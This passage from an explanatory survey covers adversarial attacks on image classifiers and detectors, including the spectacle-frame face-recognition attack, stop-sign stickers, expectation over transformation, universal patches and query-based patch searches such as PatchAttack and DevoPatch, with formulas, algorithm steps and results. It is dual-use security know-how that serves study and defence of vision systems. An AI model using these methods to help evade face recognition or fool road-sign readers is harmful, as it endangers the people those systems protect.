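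*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should be called features, arguing that a truly useful feature should help under different training methods, not just the one Ilyas and colleagues used. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, which doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability there.

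### Do robust networks classify images as people do?

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, so it should make the network rely more on features people can see. Some evidence supports this. When Salvatore and colleagues altered noise until networks confidently assigned it to a class, the results for ordinary networks still looked like noise, but the most robust networks produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with small images for which robust and ordinary networks gave different answers. People's answers tended to match those of the robust networks.

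Their own study compared robust networks on generated pictures that two of the networks confidently classified differently. The classes included golden retriever, lion and race car. Ten people judged each picture and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

Each of the four networks matched people's choices only about half the time on pictures designed around it. Ambiguity in the pictures doesn't explain this, because the majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. When people said they were certain, the majority vote was right about 93% of the time, but the networks were still right only about half the time.

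This test is severe because the search targets each network's own mistakes. On pictures made with other networks, the same four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Among 17 further robust networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. Adversarial training only controls a network's behavior near the training images, and these pictures could lie anywhere. The study shows that robust networks still differ from people, but it included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether robust ones differ less.

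Attacks on networks also slightly affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, people briefly saw an image and had to choose between two wrong labels. A perturbation aimed at one label made people choose that label more often. If the perturbation had only made the image harder to recognise, it would not have favoured either label. Veerabadran and colleagues found a similar small bias in people who had unlimited time, so at least some of the patterns that affect networks also affect human vision.

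Small perturbations may change the responses of individual sites in the brain more easily than they change a person's judgement. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes perturbations designed to alter responses in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. When fifty people tried to tell images with a small perturbation of this kind from the originals, they were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Nobody can compute the gradient of a particular person's visual system, so experiments have not yet shown whether an attack tailored to one person would work as well as one tailored to a single network.

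## 2016–2018: printed attacks and the first universal patch

An attacker who wants to fool a security camera or a car can change only the objects in front of the lens, and can't set every pixel value directly as they could in an image file. A printed attack also has to work despite the effects of the printer, the lighting and the camera, any of which may alter the pixels more than the attack does.

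### Printed photographs and spectacle frames

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing clean and attacked ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographing the pages with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures, and Inception v3 then classified them. The results below use a budget of 16 levels and a separate random sample of 102 images for each attack. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing.

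| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photos of the prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst when the images were printed and photographed, because its repeated steps produce a finer pattern that the camera loses more easily. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% to 90% of iterative attacks.

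Later attackers took the printer into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested six images with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 levels. Printing destroyed plain FGSM and PGD perturbations, but when the attack computed its loss from the network's outputs on photographed prints, accuracy often fell to zero.

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured how much printing distorts a perturbation. Their digital attack on a face-recognition network changed the pixels of a face by 1.7 levels on average, while printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore gave up on invisible changes and altered only a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image and could take any printable colour. To make the network see a chosen person $c$, they minimised

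$$\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x + r,\, c) \;+\; \kappa_1\,\text{TV}(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\,\text{NPS}(r)$$

The sum covers a set $X$ of photographs of the wearer, so the pattern $r$ on the frames has to work in all of them. At every step, the attack shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is included because cameras blur sharp contrasts. For each pixel, NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together the distances from 30 colours that the printer can produce, so the product is close to zero if the pixel is close to any one of them.

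Three of the authors printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 each and wore them on real spectacles. They attacked two networks, one that could recognise 10 people and another that could recognise 143. The wearers avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one of them needed larger frames against the 10-person network. They also tried to pass for six randomly chosen people. Four of these attempts worked in 88% to 100% of photographs, and two in only about 16%. If the system accepted only confident answers, the two least successful attempts never worked, and one of the others fell from 88% to 48%.

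Sharif and colleagues took all the photographs in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance, and the wearers kept a neutral expression. These conditions are more like those at a door with a face scanner than those on a street. Others have since put such patterns on fabric masks and medical bandages, according to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026).

### What happens when the camera moves?

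Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that printed attacks on road signs would fail because a car's camera sees each sign from many distances and angles. They attacked YOLO, a detector. A detector finds and labels each object in a scene, whereas a classifier gives the whole image one label. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference. They concluded that a car approaching an altered sign would detect it correctly in most video frames.

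The data support this less firmly than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most unaltered signs too, so an attack could cause few additional misses. The researchers also tested YOLO on signs they had altered with FGSM to fool a separate road-sign classifier, and these worked better from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% and 30%.

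The critics were right that existing attacks did not account for changes in viewpoint. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labelled "desktop computer", but no longer did so when the picture was enlarged by just 0.2%. But within five days of the critics' paper, OpenAI had a printed picture of a kitten that fooled the network from a range of distances and angles, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*.

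### Expectation over transformation

The method behind the kitten is expectation over transformation, the technique that later defeated defences based on random resizing. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set it out in full. Instead of attacking one image, the attacker chooses a range $T$ of transformations that may happen between the object and the network, such as rotation, zoom or dimmer light. The attack then looks for the altered image $x'$ that does best on average over that range:

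$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\|\text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\right]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants, and $t(x')$ is the image as the network receives it. The second term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. LAB is a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. Nobody can compute the average over every possible transformation, so at each step the attack samples some at random, computes the gradient through each and averages the results.

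Averaging the logarithm of the target label's probability favours changes that work moderately well under every transformation. Suppose a picture has to fool the network at three zoom levels. With one version, the network gives the target label a probability of 99% at the first level and 1% at the other two, for an average logarithm of −3.07. With another, it gives 60% at all three, for an average of −0.51. Expectation over transformation therefore selects the second version, even though the first would be better for an attack at the first zoom level alone.

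The method also works for solid objects. For a given pose and lighting, each pixel in a computer rendering is a weighted sum of the colours on the object's surface, plus a constant. The attacker can therefore compute gradients through the rendering and use them to adjust the surface colours. For objects meant for 3D printing, Athalye and colleagues sampled from all rotations, brightness changes from half to double, and errors in each printed colour. All the attacks were white-box attacks on Inception v3, each with a randomly chosen target class.

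| Attacked object | Views tested | Classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, digital | 1,000 of each | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated solid objects | 100 of each | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% |

Inception v3 classified the printed turtle correctly in only 2% of photographs and the baseball in 10%. Wrong answers other than the target were often related to it, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. Two printed objects are a small sample, but they show that an attack can still work when the viewpoint changes. Covering a wider range of views requires a larger change to the object, and the method does not guarantee that the attack will work outside that range.

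### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked real road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They optimised the change to a sign over digitally altered copies and over photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated views alone may miss some physical effects. They also reused the non-printability score from the spectacle-frame attack.

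A mask confined the changes to chosen parts of the sign. To position the mask, the researchers first let the attack alter the whole sign but penalised the sum of all changes, which pushes the changes towards the most vulnerable areas. They then placed stickers there and optimised the stickers' colours. The stickers resembled graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing.

They tested the signs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then drove towards the signs at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the network classified the altered sign as the chosen speed limit and had classified the unaltered sign correctly under matching conditions.

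| Change to the stop sign | Network | 15 fixed positions | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | Trained on US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | Trained on US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers forming the words "love" and "hate" | Trained on US signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | Trained mostly on German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

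However, Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the network. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and his co-authors pointed out that cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to locate the sign on its own and rarely frames it exactly, so the pattern's position in the network's input varies slightly.

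With less careful crops, the stickers still produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on one network and 60% on the other, so hand-cropping did not fully explain their success. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the method because the original changes were not enough to fool a detector.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that a printed attack on a stop sign takes expertise, while anyone can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection is strong for stop signs but weaker for face recognition, where the attacker wants to pass as someone else, not just hide.

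### The patch that works in any scene

Each of these attacks needed a particular face, sign or object. Brown and colleagues removed that requirement at the end of 2017. Their patch, placed next to a banana, makes a classifier label the picture a toaster without changing the banana itself. The attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture.

They define an operator $A(p, x, l, t)$ that takes a patch $p$, a photograph $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator transforms the patch and pastes it over the photograph at that location. If $m$ is 1 for the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, the result is

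$$A(p, x, l, t) = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot t(p)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $t(p)$ is the transformed patch in its place. The photograph's own pixels disappear under the patch, so no budget limits the change there. The best patch for a target label $\hat y$ solves

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

This is expectation over transformation with two additions: the average also covers the photographs $x$ in a training set and the possible locations $l$. In practice the attacker repeats four steps:

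1. Draw a random photograph, location, rotation and size.
2. Paste the patch into the photograph accordingly.
3. Compute the probability that the network gives "toaster", and its gradient with respect to the patch's pixels.
4. Change the patch slightly in the direction that raises this probability.

Brown and colleagues optimised one patch on five ImageNet networks together (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and made other patches for single networks. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. They tested every patch at a range of sizes, each on 400 new photographs with the patch in a random place.

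The control was a picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, to test whether the network was correctly recognising something like a toaster in the photograph. This picture was far less effective than the patches at the same sizes, so the patches were not working simply as pictures of toasters.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, interpret the white-box results as showing about 90% success once the patch covers about 10% of the image. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35%. A patch meant to fool an unseen network in any scene must be much larger than one made for a white-box attack on one image at one fixed location.

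Brown and colleagues printed the five-network patch on an ordinary colour printer, and the resulting sticker changed VGG16's classification from "banana" (97%) to "toaster" (99%). On Demitasse, a phone app whose network they had not used, the patch worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may have weakened it. From 2020, PatchAttack let attackers search for a patch using the target's own outputs instead.

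### Why defences against small changes do not cover patches

A patch changes a small number of pixels by a large amount. The table compares two patches that change each value they cover by 0.4, on a 0-to-1 scale, with a perturbation that changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255.

| Change | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 everywhere | 50,176 | 12 | 8 levels |
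| Patch over 3% of the image | 1,505 | 27 | 102 levels |
| Patch over 10% of the image | 5,018 | 49 | 102 levels |

The 3% patch covers about 4,516 colour values, so its L2 size is 0.4 × √4,516, or about 27. A patch covering just 0.6% of the image would match the L2 size of the change that covers the whole image.

Adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels never changes any pixel by 102 levels, and the measured robust accuracy does not measure resistance to changes that large. Raising the budget to 102 levels for every pixel would not help, because the attacker could then turn the whole photograph grey, apart from pixels that were nearly black or nearly white. A defence against patches needs to limit the area the attacker can change instead.

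A network trained against small changes may still gain some resistance to patches. Brown and colleagues did not test such a network, and *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes an attack on a stop-sign detector, calls it unclear whether adversarial training would help against such large, obvious changes. The patch's larger L2 size also does not make it stronger in every model. In a linear model whose weights all have the same size, changing the whole image by 8/255 could move the score 2.6 times as far as the 3% patch.

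### Does the patch draw the network's attention?

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because each ImageNet photograph has only one correct label, even when it shows several things. A network therefore has to learn which item stands out most, and they argue that the patch stands out more than any real object. If so, an object detector should report both the banana and a toaster.

Karmon and colleagues tested this explanation with a smaller patch, called LaVAN, that exists only in digital images. It measures 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or 2% of the area, and they kept it away from the main object. The attack raises the target class's score while lowering the score of whichever class currently ranks highest. A patch made for one image and one position stopped working when they moved it by one pixel. To make universal patches, they optimised across 100 photographs and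 random positions, as Brown and colleagues had, but without rotating or resizing the patch.

They made patches for 14 targets and placed each in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With valid pixel values, the patches produced the target label 74.1% of the time on Inception v3, the network used to make them. The rate was 89% when the patch could also contain values outside the range of a real image. Success varied greatly by target, with "baseball" easy and "volcano" hard.

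To see what the network was responding to, Karmon and colleagues followed the gradient from each attacked image back towards the original label and recorded which pixels changed. They expected most of the change to fall on the patch if the network was responding mainly to it. For patches with valid pixel values, the 42-by-42 window with the most change overlapped the patch in only 5.4% of cases. When they ranked windows by their single largest change, the overlap occurred in 0.6% of cases.

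A randomly placed window would overlap a corner patch about 3% of the time, so 5.4% is slightly above chance and 0.6% is below it. Neither figure fits the idea that the patch dominates the picture. But the gradient shows where a small change would most easily alter the answer, which may not be the region that caused the error. Sharpening the car may be the easiest way to restore "sports car", even if the patch alone made the network answer "iPod".

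## 2020: PatchAttack

A patch made with one network's gradients may have almost no effect on another network. In *PatchAttack* (2020), Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' method to make a patch on VGG19 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each patch covered about 9% of the image. The patches produced the chosen label for 98.2% of images on VGG19, but for at most 1.7% on four other networks.

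An attacker who lacks the target model's weights but can read its output scores can search for a patch by querying the model. Yang and colleagues aimed to do this for one picture at a time, with few queries and for a label of the attacker's choice. The main difficulty is the number of variables. A patch of 45 by 45 pixels has 6,075 colour values, so measuring the slope for every value, at two queries each, would take 12,150 queries, and the attacker would still have to decide where to put the patch.

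### Blank rectangles

Yang and colleagues improved on a method that began as a test of classifiers. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) studied how well networks handle changes that should not affect the label, such as distortions or objects blocking the view. In one experiment, they blanked out three rectangles in photographs of faces and searched for positions that made a face-recognition network misidentify the person.

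They gave each arrangement θ of the rectangles a weight:

$$w(\theta) = \left(1 - p_{\text{correct}}(\theta)\right) e^{-O(\theta)/\sigma^2}$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the right person, $O$ is the number of blank pixels, and σ sets how heavily the area counts. The weight is high if the network is likely to be wrong and the rectangles are small. The Metropolis algorithm, a standard sampling method, then moves from one arrangement to the next:

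1. Shift the corners of the rectangles by small random amounts and submit the new picture.
2. If the weight has risen, keep the new arrangement.
3. If it has fallen, keep the new arrangement with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. Otherwise go back.

The search therefore has a 50% chance of keeping an arrangement with half the weight of the previous one. Accepting some worse arrangements lets the search leave a position that no small shift can improve. After 1,000 steps on each face, Fawzi and Frossard found that fairly small rectangles could change the predicted name, often by covering the nose.

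Each step of the search depends only on the current arrangement, so the search keeps no record of which parts of the picture have mattered so far. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a method that keeps such a record.

### Plain patches placed by an agent

PatchAttack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries a series of actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. The agent here is a small neural network that the attacker trains separately for each picture.

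In the plain version, the agent places three grey rectangles by choosing the coordinates of two opposite corners for each. This takes four numbers per rectangle, or 12 actions in all. The agent's main part is an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. At each step, the LSTM uses the numbers already chosen to assign a probability to every possible value of the next number, and the agent draws one value according to these probabilities. In a second version, the agent also chooses a red, green and blue value for each rectangle, which brings the total to 21 actions.

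The attacker then submits the picture with the rectangles in place and computes the reward from the target's scores. For the two kinds of attack, it is

$$r_{\text{targeted}} = \ln p_{\text{target}} - \frac{A}{\sigma^2}, \qquad r_{\text{untargeted}} = \ln\left(1 - p_{\text{correct}}\right) - \frac{A}{\sigma^2}$$

where $A$ is the area of the rectangles. The untargeted reward is the logarithm of Fawzi and Frossard's weight, so the two methods prefer the same arrangements and differ in how they look for them.

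To train the agent, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -r \sum_t \ln P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the agent gave to each action it took. The target contributes only the number $r$. All the slopes belong to the agent's own network, so the attacker can compute them without any access to the target's weights.

The rewards are never positive, so this formula alone would make every arrangement the agent tries less likely. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, which is usually an average of recent rewards. Suppose one arrangement leaves the correct class with a probability of 60%, and another of the same area leaves it with 20%. Apart from the area term, the rewards are ln 0.4 = −0.92 and ln 0.8 = −0.22. Subtracting their average of −0.57 gives −0.35 and +0.35, so training makes the first arrangement less likely and the second more likely.

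Plain patches worked well when any wrong label would do, but usually failed to produce a chosen one. A rectangle over a dog's face hides much of the evidence for "dog", so the network gives another label. To get the label "lionfish", the picture must contain features that the network associates with lionfish, and a plain rectangle has very few. On ResNet-50, coloured rectangles still produced the chosen label for 25.9% of images, so colour and outline are sometimes enough.

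### A dictionary of textures

Yang and colleagues prepared textures for every class in advance. This takes no queries to the target model, but it requires labelled photographs of each class and a network whose weights are available. They used the ImageNet training set and VGG19.

They described a texture by its Gram matrices, which researchers had earlier used to repaint photographs in the style of a painting. Each layer of VGG19 has many filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the picture. For filters $a$ and $b$ with maps $F_a$ and $F_b$, the matrix entry is

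$$G_{ab} = \sum_{p} F_a(p)\, F_b(p)$$

where $p$ runs over the positions. Suppose a filter for stripes responds with (2, 0, 1, 0) at four positions and a filter for orange with (1, 0, 1, 0). Their entry is 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3. If the four positions change places, both lists change in the same way and the sum is still 3. The matrix therefore records that stripes and orange occur together, but not where.

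The dictionary takes four steps to build:

1. Run Grad-CAM, a method that scores how much each region of a picture contributes to a network's answer, on every training photograph. Mask all regions that score below 0.8 out of 1, so that the background does not enter the texture.
2. Compute the Gram matrices at four layers of VGG19 and join them into one long list of numbers, $\bar G$.
3. Sort the lists for each class into 30 clusters and keep the centre of each cluster.
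4. For each centre, start from random noise and adjust the pixels of a new image for 10,000 steps, minimising $\lambda(\bar G - G_t)^2$. Here $G_t$ is the corresponding list for the new image and λ is a fixed weight.

The result is 30 texture images for each of 1,000 classes, or 30,000 in all.

The agent now chooses five numbers for each patch: two for its position in the photograph, one for which of the class's 30 textures to use, and two for where to cut the patch from that texture image. These replace thousands of colour values, but the attack can no longer try patterns that are missing from the dictionary.

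All patches are squares of a fixed size, so the reward no longer needs an area penalty. A patch covering 4% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture has 2,007 pixels, or about 45 by 45. Each agent places only one patch. If the attack has not succeeded when the agent's training ends, the patch stays where it is and a new agent looks for the best way to add another. The number of patches can therefore range from one to the limit, depending on how hard the picture is to attack.

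### Results on ResNet-50

Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, of which ResNet-50 classified 72.8% correctly before the attack. For untargeted attacks, they allowed up to 10,000 queries per image:

| Untargeted attack | Accuracy left | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis search, grey rectangles | 0.4% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Agent, grey rectangles | 0.0% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
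| Agent, coloured rectangles | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Agent, up to four textured patches of 4% | 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| Agent, up to eight textured patches of 2% | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |

For targeted attacks, the limit was 50,000 queries:

| Targeted attack | Success rate | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis search, grey rectangles | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| Agent, coloured rectangles | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
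| Agent, up to ten textured patches of 2% | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Agent, up to ten textured patches of 4% | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Agent, up to ten textured patches of 10% | 100.0% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

The attacker can use fewer queries by covering more of the picture. With 4% patches, a targeted attack used about two and a half patches on average. Results were very similar on three other networks, DenseNet121, ResNeXt50 and MobileNetV2. None of these networks were used to make the textures, so textures taken from VGG19 work much better on other networks than patches fitted to VGG19's gradients.

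The attacks compared in the tables differ in both their patches and their search method. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues also ran the Metropolis search with the textured patches. With up to ten patches of 4% each, its targeted success rate was 99.8%, and the patches covered 10.89% of the picture. The textures therefore account for almost all of the rise in success. The agent makes the search faster, reducing the number of queries from 14,345 to 8,643 for targeted attacks and from 3,523 to 1,137 for untargeted ones.

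### A denoising network and a shape-trained network

Two of PatchAttack's five authors had helped design a defence called Feature Denoising, which combines adversarial training with extra layers that smooth the network's feature maps. A ResNet-152 with this defence classified 61.6% of clean images correctly, and 45.5% after a 100-step PGD attack with full access to its weights.

The second defence was a network trained to rely less on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on it, and had trained this one on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which every object keeps its shape but takes on a random texture. Yang and colleagues expected this network to be the best available defence against their attack. It classified 73.7% of the clean images correctly.

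The table compares both with the undefended ResNet-50. The untargeted attacks used up to eight patches of 2%, and the targeted ones up to ten of 4%. (The paper labels the untargeted patches for the two defended networks as 10% each, but their average total area is about 3%, so this must be a slip.)

| Network | Accuracy left, untargeted | Area | Queries | Success, targeted | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
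| ResNet-50 | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Feature Denoising | 1.3% | 2.91% | 867 | 94.6% | 13.40% | 13,932 |
| Shape-trained | 0.2% | 3.17% | 1,031 | 100.0% | 10.31% | 9,229 |

Plain patches worked even better against Feature Denoising. Coloured rectangles reduced its accuracy to zero while covering an average of 0.48% of the picture, about the area of a 16-by-16-pixel square. On ResNet-50, they had to cover 11 times that area.

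This result is not evidence that adversarial training makes a network weaker, because Yang and colleagues did not test an ordinary ResNet-152 for comparison, and the training behind Feature Denoising never included a patch. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three architectures under a different patch attack, and the adversarially trained versions resisted it better in every case.

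The denoising network was easy to make misclassify a picture but harder to make give a chosen label, which required patches that covered more of the picture and about 60% more queries. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) found a stronger form of this pattern when they applied ready-made universal patches to many networks. Adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as ordinary ones, but almost never gave the label that the patch was made to produce.

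### What the shape result says about texture

The shape-trained network did no better than ResNet-50, so changing the textures in the training pictures gave no useful protection against this attack. The network may still have classified most ordinary photographs by shape, since a network that does so may also respond to a strong texture, especially when an attacker can choose the texture and its position by trial and error.

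The patches may also contain shapes. A Gram matrix keeps the patterns in a picture and discards only their positions. At the deepest of the four VGG19 layers, each filter responds to a region 84 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of a 4% patch. A texture image can therefore reproduce fragments of an object, such as an eye or part of a fin, and a network trained to detect shapes might well respond to those.

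Repeating the attack with the fragments broken up would help separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues did not try this. They also report no results with plain patches for the shape-trained network. Their experiments show that a few small pieces of texture, without the whole object, were enough to make an ordinary network give a chosen label for nearly every image.

### What the attack requires

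PatchAttack needs the target model's scores and has to start again for every new picture, using roughly a thousand queries for an untargeted attack and several thousand for a targeted one. The toaster sticker of 2017 was made with gradients, but it could then be used without any queries.

PatchAttack pastes each patch into an image file at an exact position. It was not designed for printed patches, so it does not average over camera angles, distances or lighting. An attacker could add such variations, but the attack would then need more queries. Anyone who looks at the picture will notice the patches, so they suit an attack on an automatic system that no person is watching.

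PatchAttack's success rates of over 99% are hard to compare with those of other black-box attacks. Mahmood and Rathbun warn that papers count success under different limits, and they place PatchAttack among the attacks with no bound on the distance from the original image. Square Attack can change every pixel only slightly, while PatchAttack can replace pixels completely. PatchAttack's limits on area are also loose, since four patches of 4% can cover 16% of a picture and ten patches of 10% could cover all of it. The average areas in the tables are therefore as important as the success rates.

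### Random search does better with small patches

Two months after PatchAttack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sparse-RS* that an attacker needs neither the agent nor the dictionary. Their method applies Square Attack's random search to a single patch, initially filled with randomly placed squares of pure colour. Each step either repaints a square inside the patch or moves the whole patch, and the moves get shorter as the search goes on.

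They compared this with PatchAttack's textured version on 500 images, allowing 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 50,000 for a targeted one. The last row shows results for an attack that uses the network's gradients. All the figures are for a ResNet.

| Attack | Untargeted success, one 20×20 patch | Median queries | Targeted success, one 40×40 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack, textured | 49.0% | 5,280 | 6.0% |
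| Sparse-RS | 79.5% | 438 | 55.6% |
| White-box attack | 82.2% | none | 94.8% |

The patches cover either 0.8% or 3.2% of the picture. At the smaller size, random search came close to the attack with full access to the model, except on targeted attacks, where a wide gap remained.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PatchAttack, which gets much of its strength from adding patches until the label changes but could place only one here. It also stopped early on some images, before using all its queries. Still, the difference is large, probably because PatchAttack takes its textures from a dictionary. A piece of texture is a good first guess, but the attack cannot improve its individual pixels, and each one matters in a very small patch.

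The same random search can make universal patches using only scores. A 50-by-50-pixel patch made for a VGG network with a budget of 100,000 queries produced the chosen label in 70.8% of tests, compared with 3.3% for patches made with gradients on a ResNet and then tried on the VGG network. *BB-PATCH* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024), a later attack of this kind, estimated gradients from queries and reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 68.0% to 34.2% with a universal patch.

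### When the attacker sees only the label

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced DevoPatch, which removed the need for the target's scores. The attacker cuts a rectangle out of a real photograph that the target already gives the desired label and pastes it into the same position in the picture under attack. Four whole numbers, the coordinates of two corners, describe the patch.

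The search starts with ten large rectangles that all produce the desired label. To make a new one, it takes the smallest rectangle so far, adds the difference between two of the others to its coordinates, and shifts each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1. If the new rectangle produces the label and is smaller than the largest of the ten, it replaces the largest.

The researchers compared three attacks on ResNet-152 with only labels available. They kept the patch areas nearly equal, at about 10% of the picture for untargeted attacks and 24% for targeted ones. To run the two score-based attacks, they turned each label into a rough substitute for scores.

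| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack, textured | 84.8% | 2,768 | 82.0% | 12,614 |
| Sparse-RS | 55.4% | 4,754 | 0.1% | 49,950 |
| DevoPatch | 100.0% | 1,350 | 100.0% | 1,262 |

Textures are a handicap in small patches, but they help when the attacker sees only the predicted label. Random search improves a patch through many small gains in the scores, which this attacker cannot see. A piece of the right texture often produces the target label by luck, whereas squares of random colour almost never do.

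DevoPatch's perfect score is partly a result of how its search works. The search can begin with the whole of the second photograph, which already has the desired label, and then only has to find how far the rectangle can shrink. For targeted attacks, it shrank to 23.78% of the picture on average, the area of a square 109 pixels on a side. A piece of that size may show much of a real lionfish, and "lionfish" is then a reasonable label for a picture that contains two things. Brown and colleagues had guarded against this problem by comparing their patch with a picture of a real toaster. The problem arises less often with a texture patch, because it does not show a complete object.

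### Are vision transformers harder to fool with patches?

Vision transformers became common after PatchAttack appeared, and at first they seemed to resist it. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran the untargeted textured version of PatchAttack on ResNet-50 and on DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Both classified about 77% of clean images correctly. With up to four patches covering at most 10% of the picture, accuracy fell to 19.7% for ResNet-50 and 47.7% for DeiT-S.

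The two networks had also been trained differently. DeiT-S had trained on pictures altered in three ways, including CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one training photograph with a piece of another. This resembles what a textured patch does. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same three alterations, its accuracy under attack rose to 48.6%, about the same as the transformer's. CutMix alone brought it to 49.1%, and CutMix with one of the other two brought it to 52.4%. The transformer's apparent advantage therefore came from its training pictures. The result also suggests that CutMix could serve as a partial defence. It does not require computing attacks during training, and it left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

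Attacks that use gradients can reverse the ranking. A transformer divides the picture into small square tiles, and *Patch-Fool* (2022), an attack designed for transformers, changes whole tiles. With one tile changed, DeiT-S's accuracy was 16.31 percentage points lower than ResNet-50's. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) also found that adversarial patches fooled DeiT more easily than ResNet, but that DeiT coped better with natural damage to the same tiles. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, another transformer, XCiT-S, withstood patches better than both DeiT-S and ResNet-50.

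## 2019–2026: patches against detectors and cameras, and defences against them

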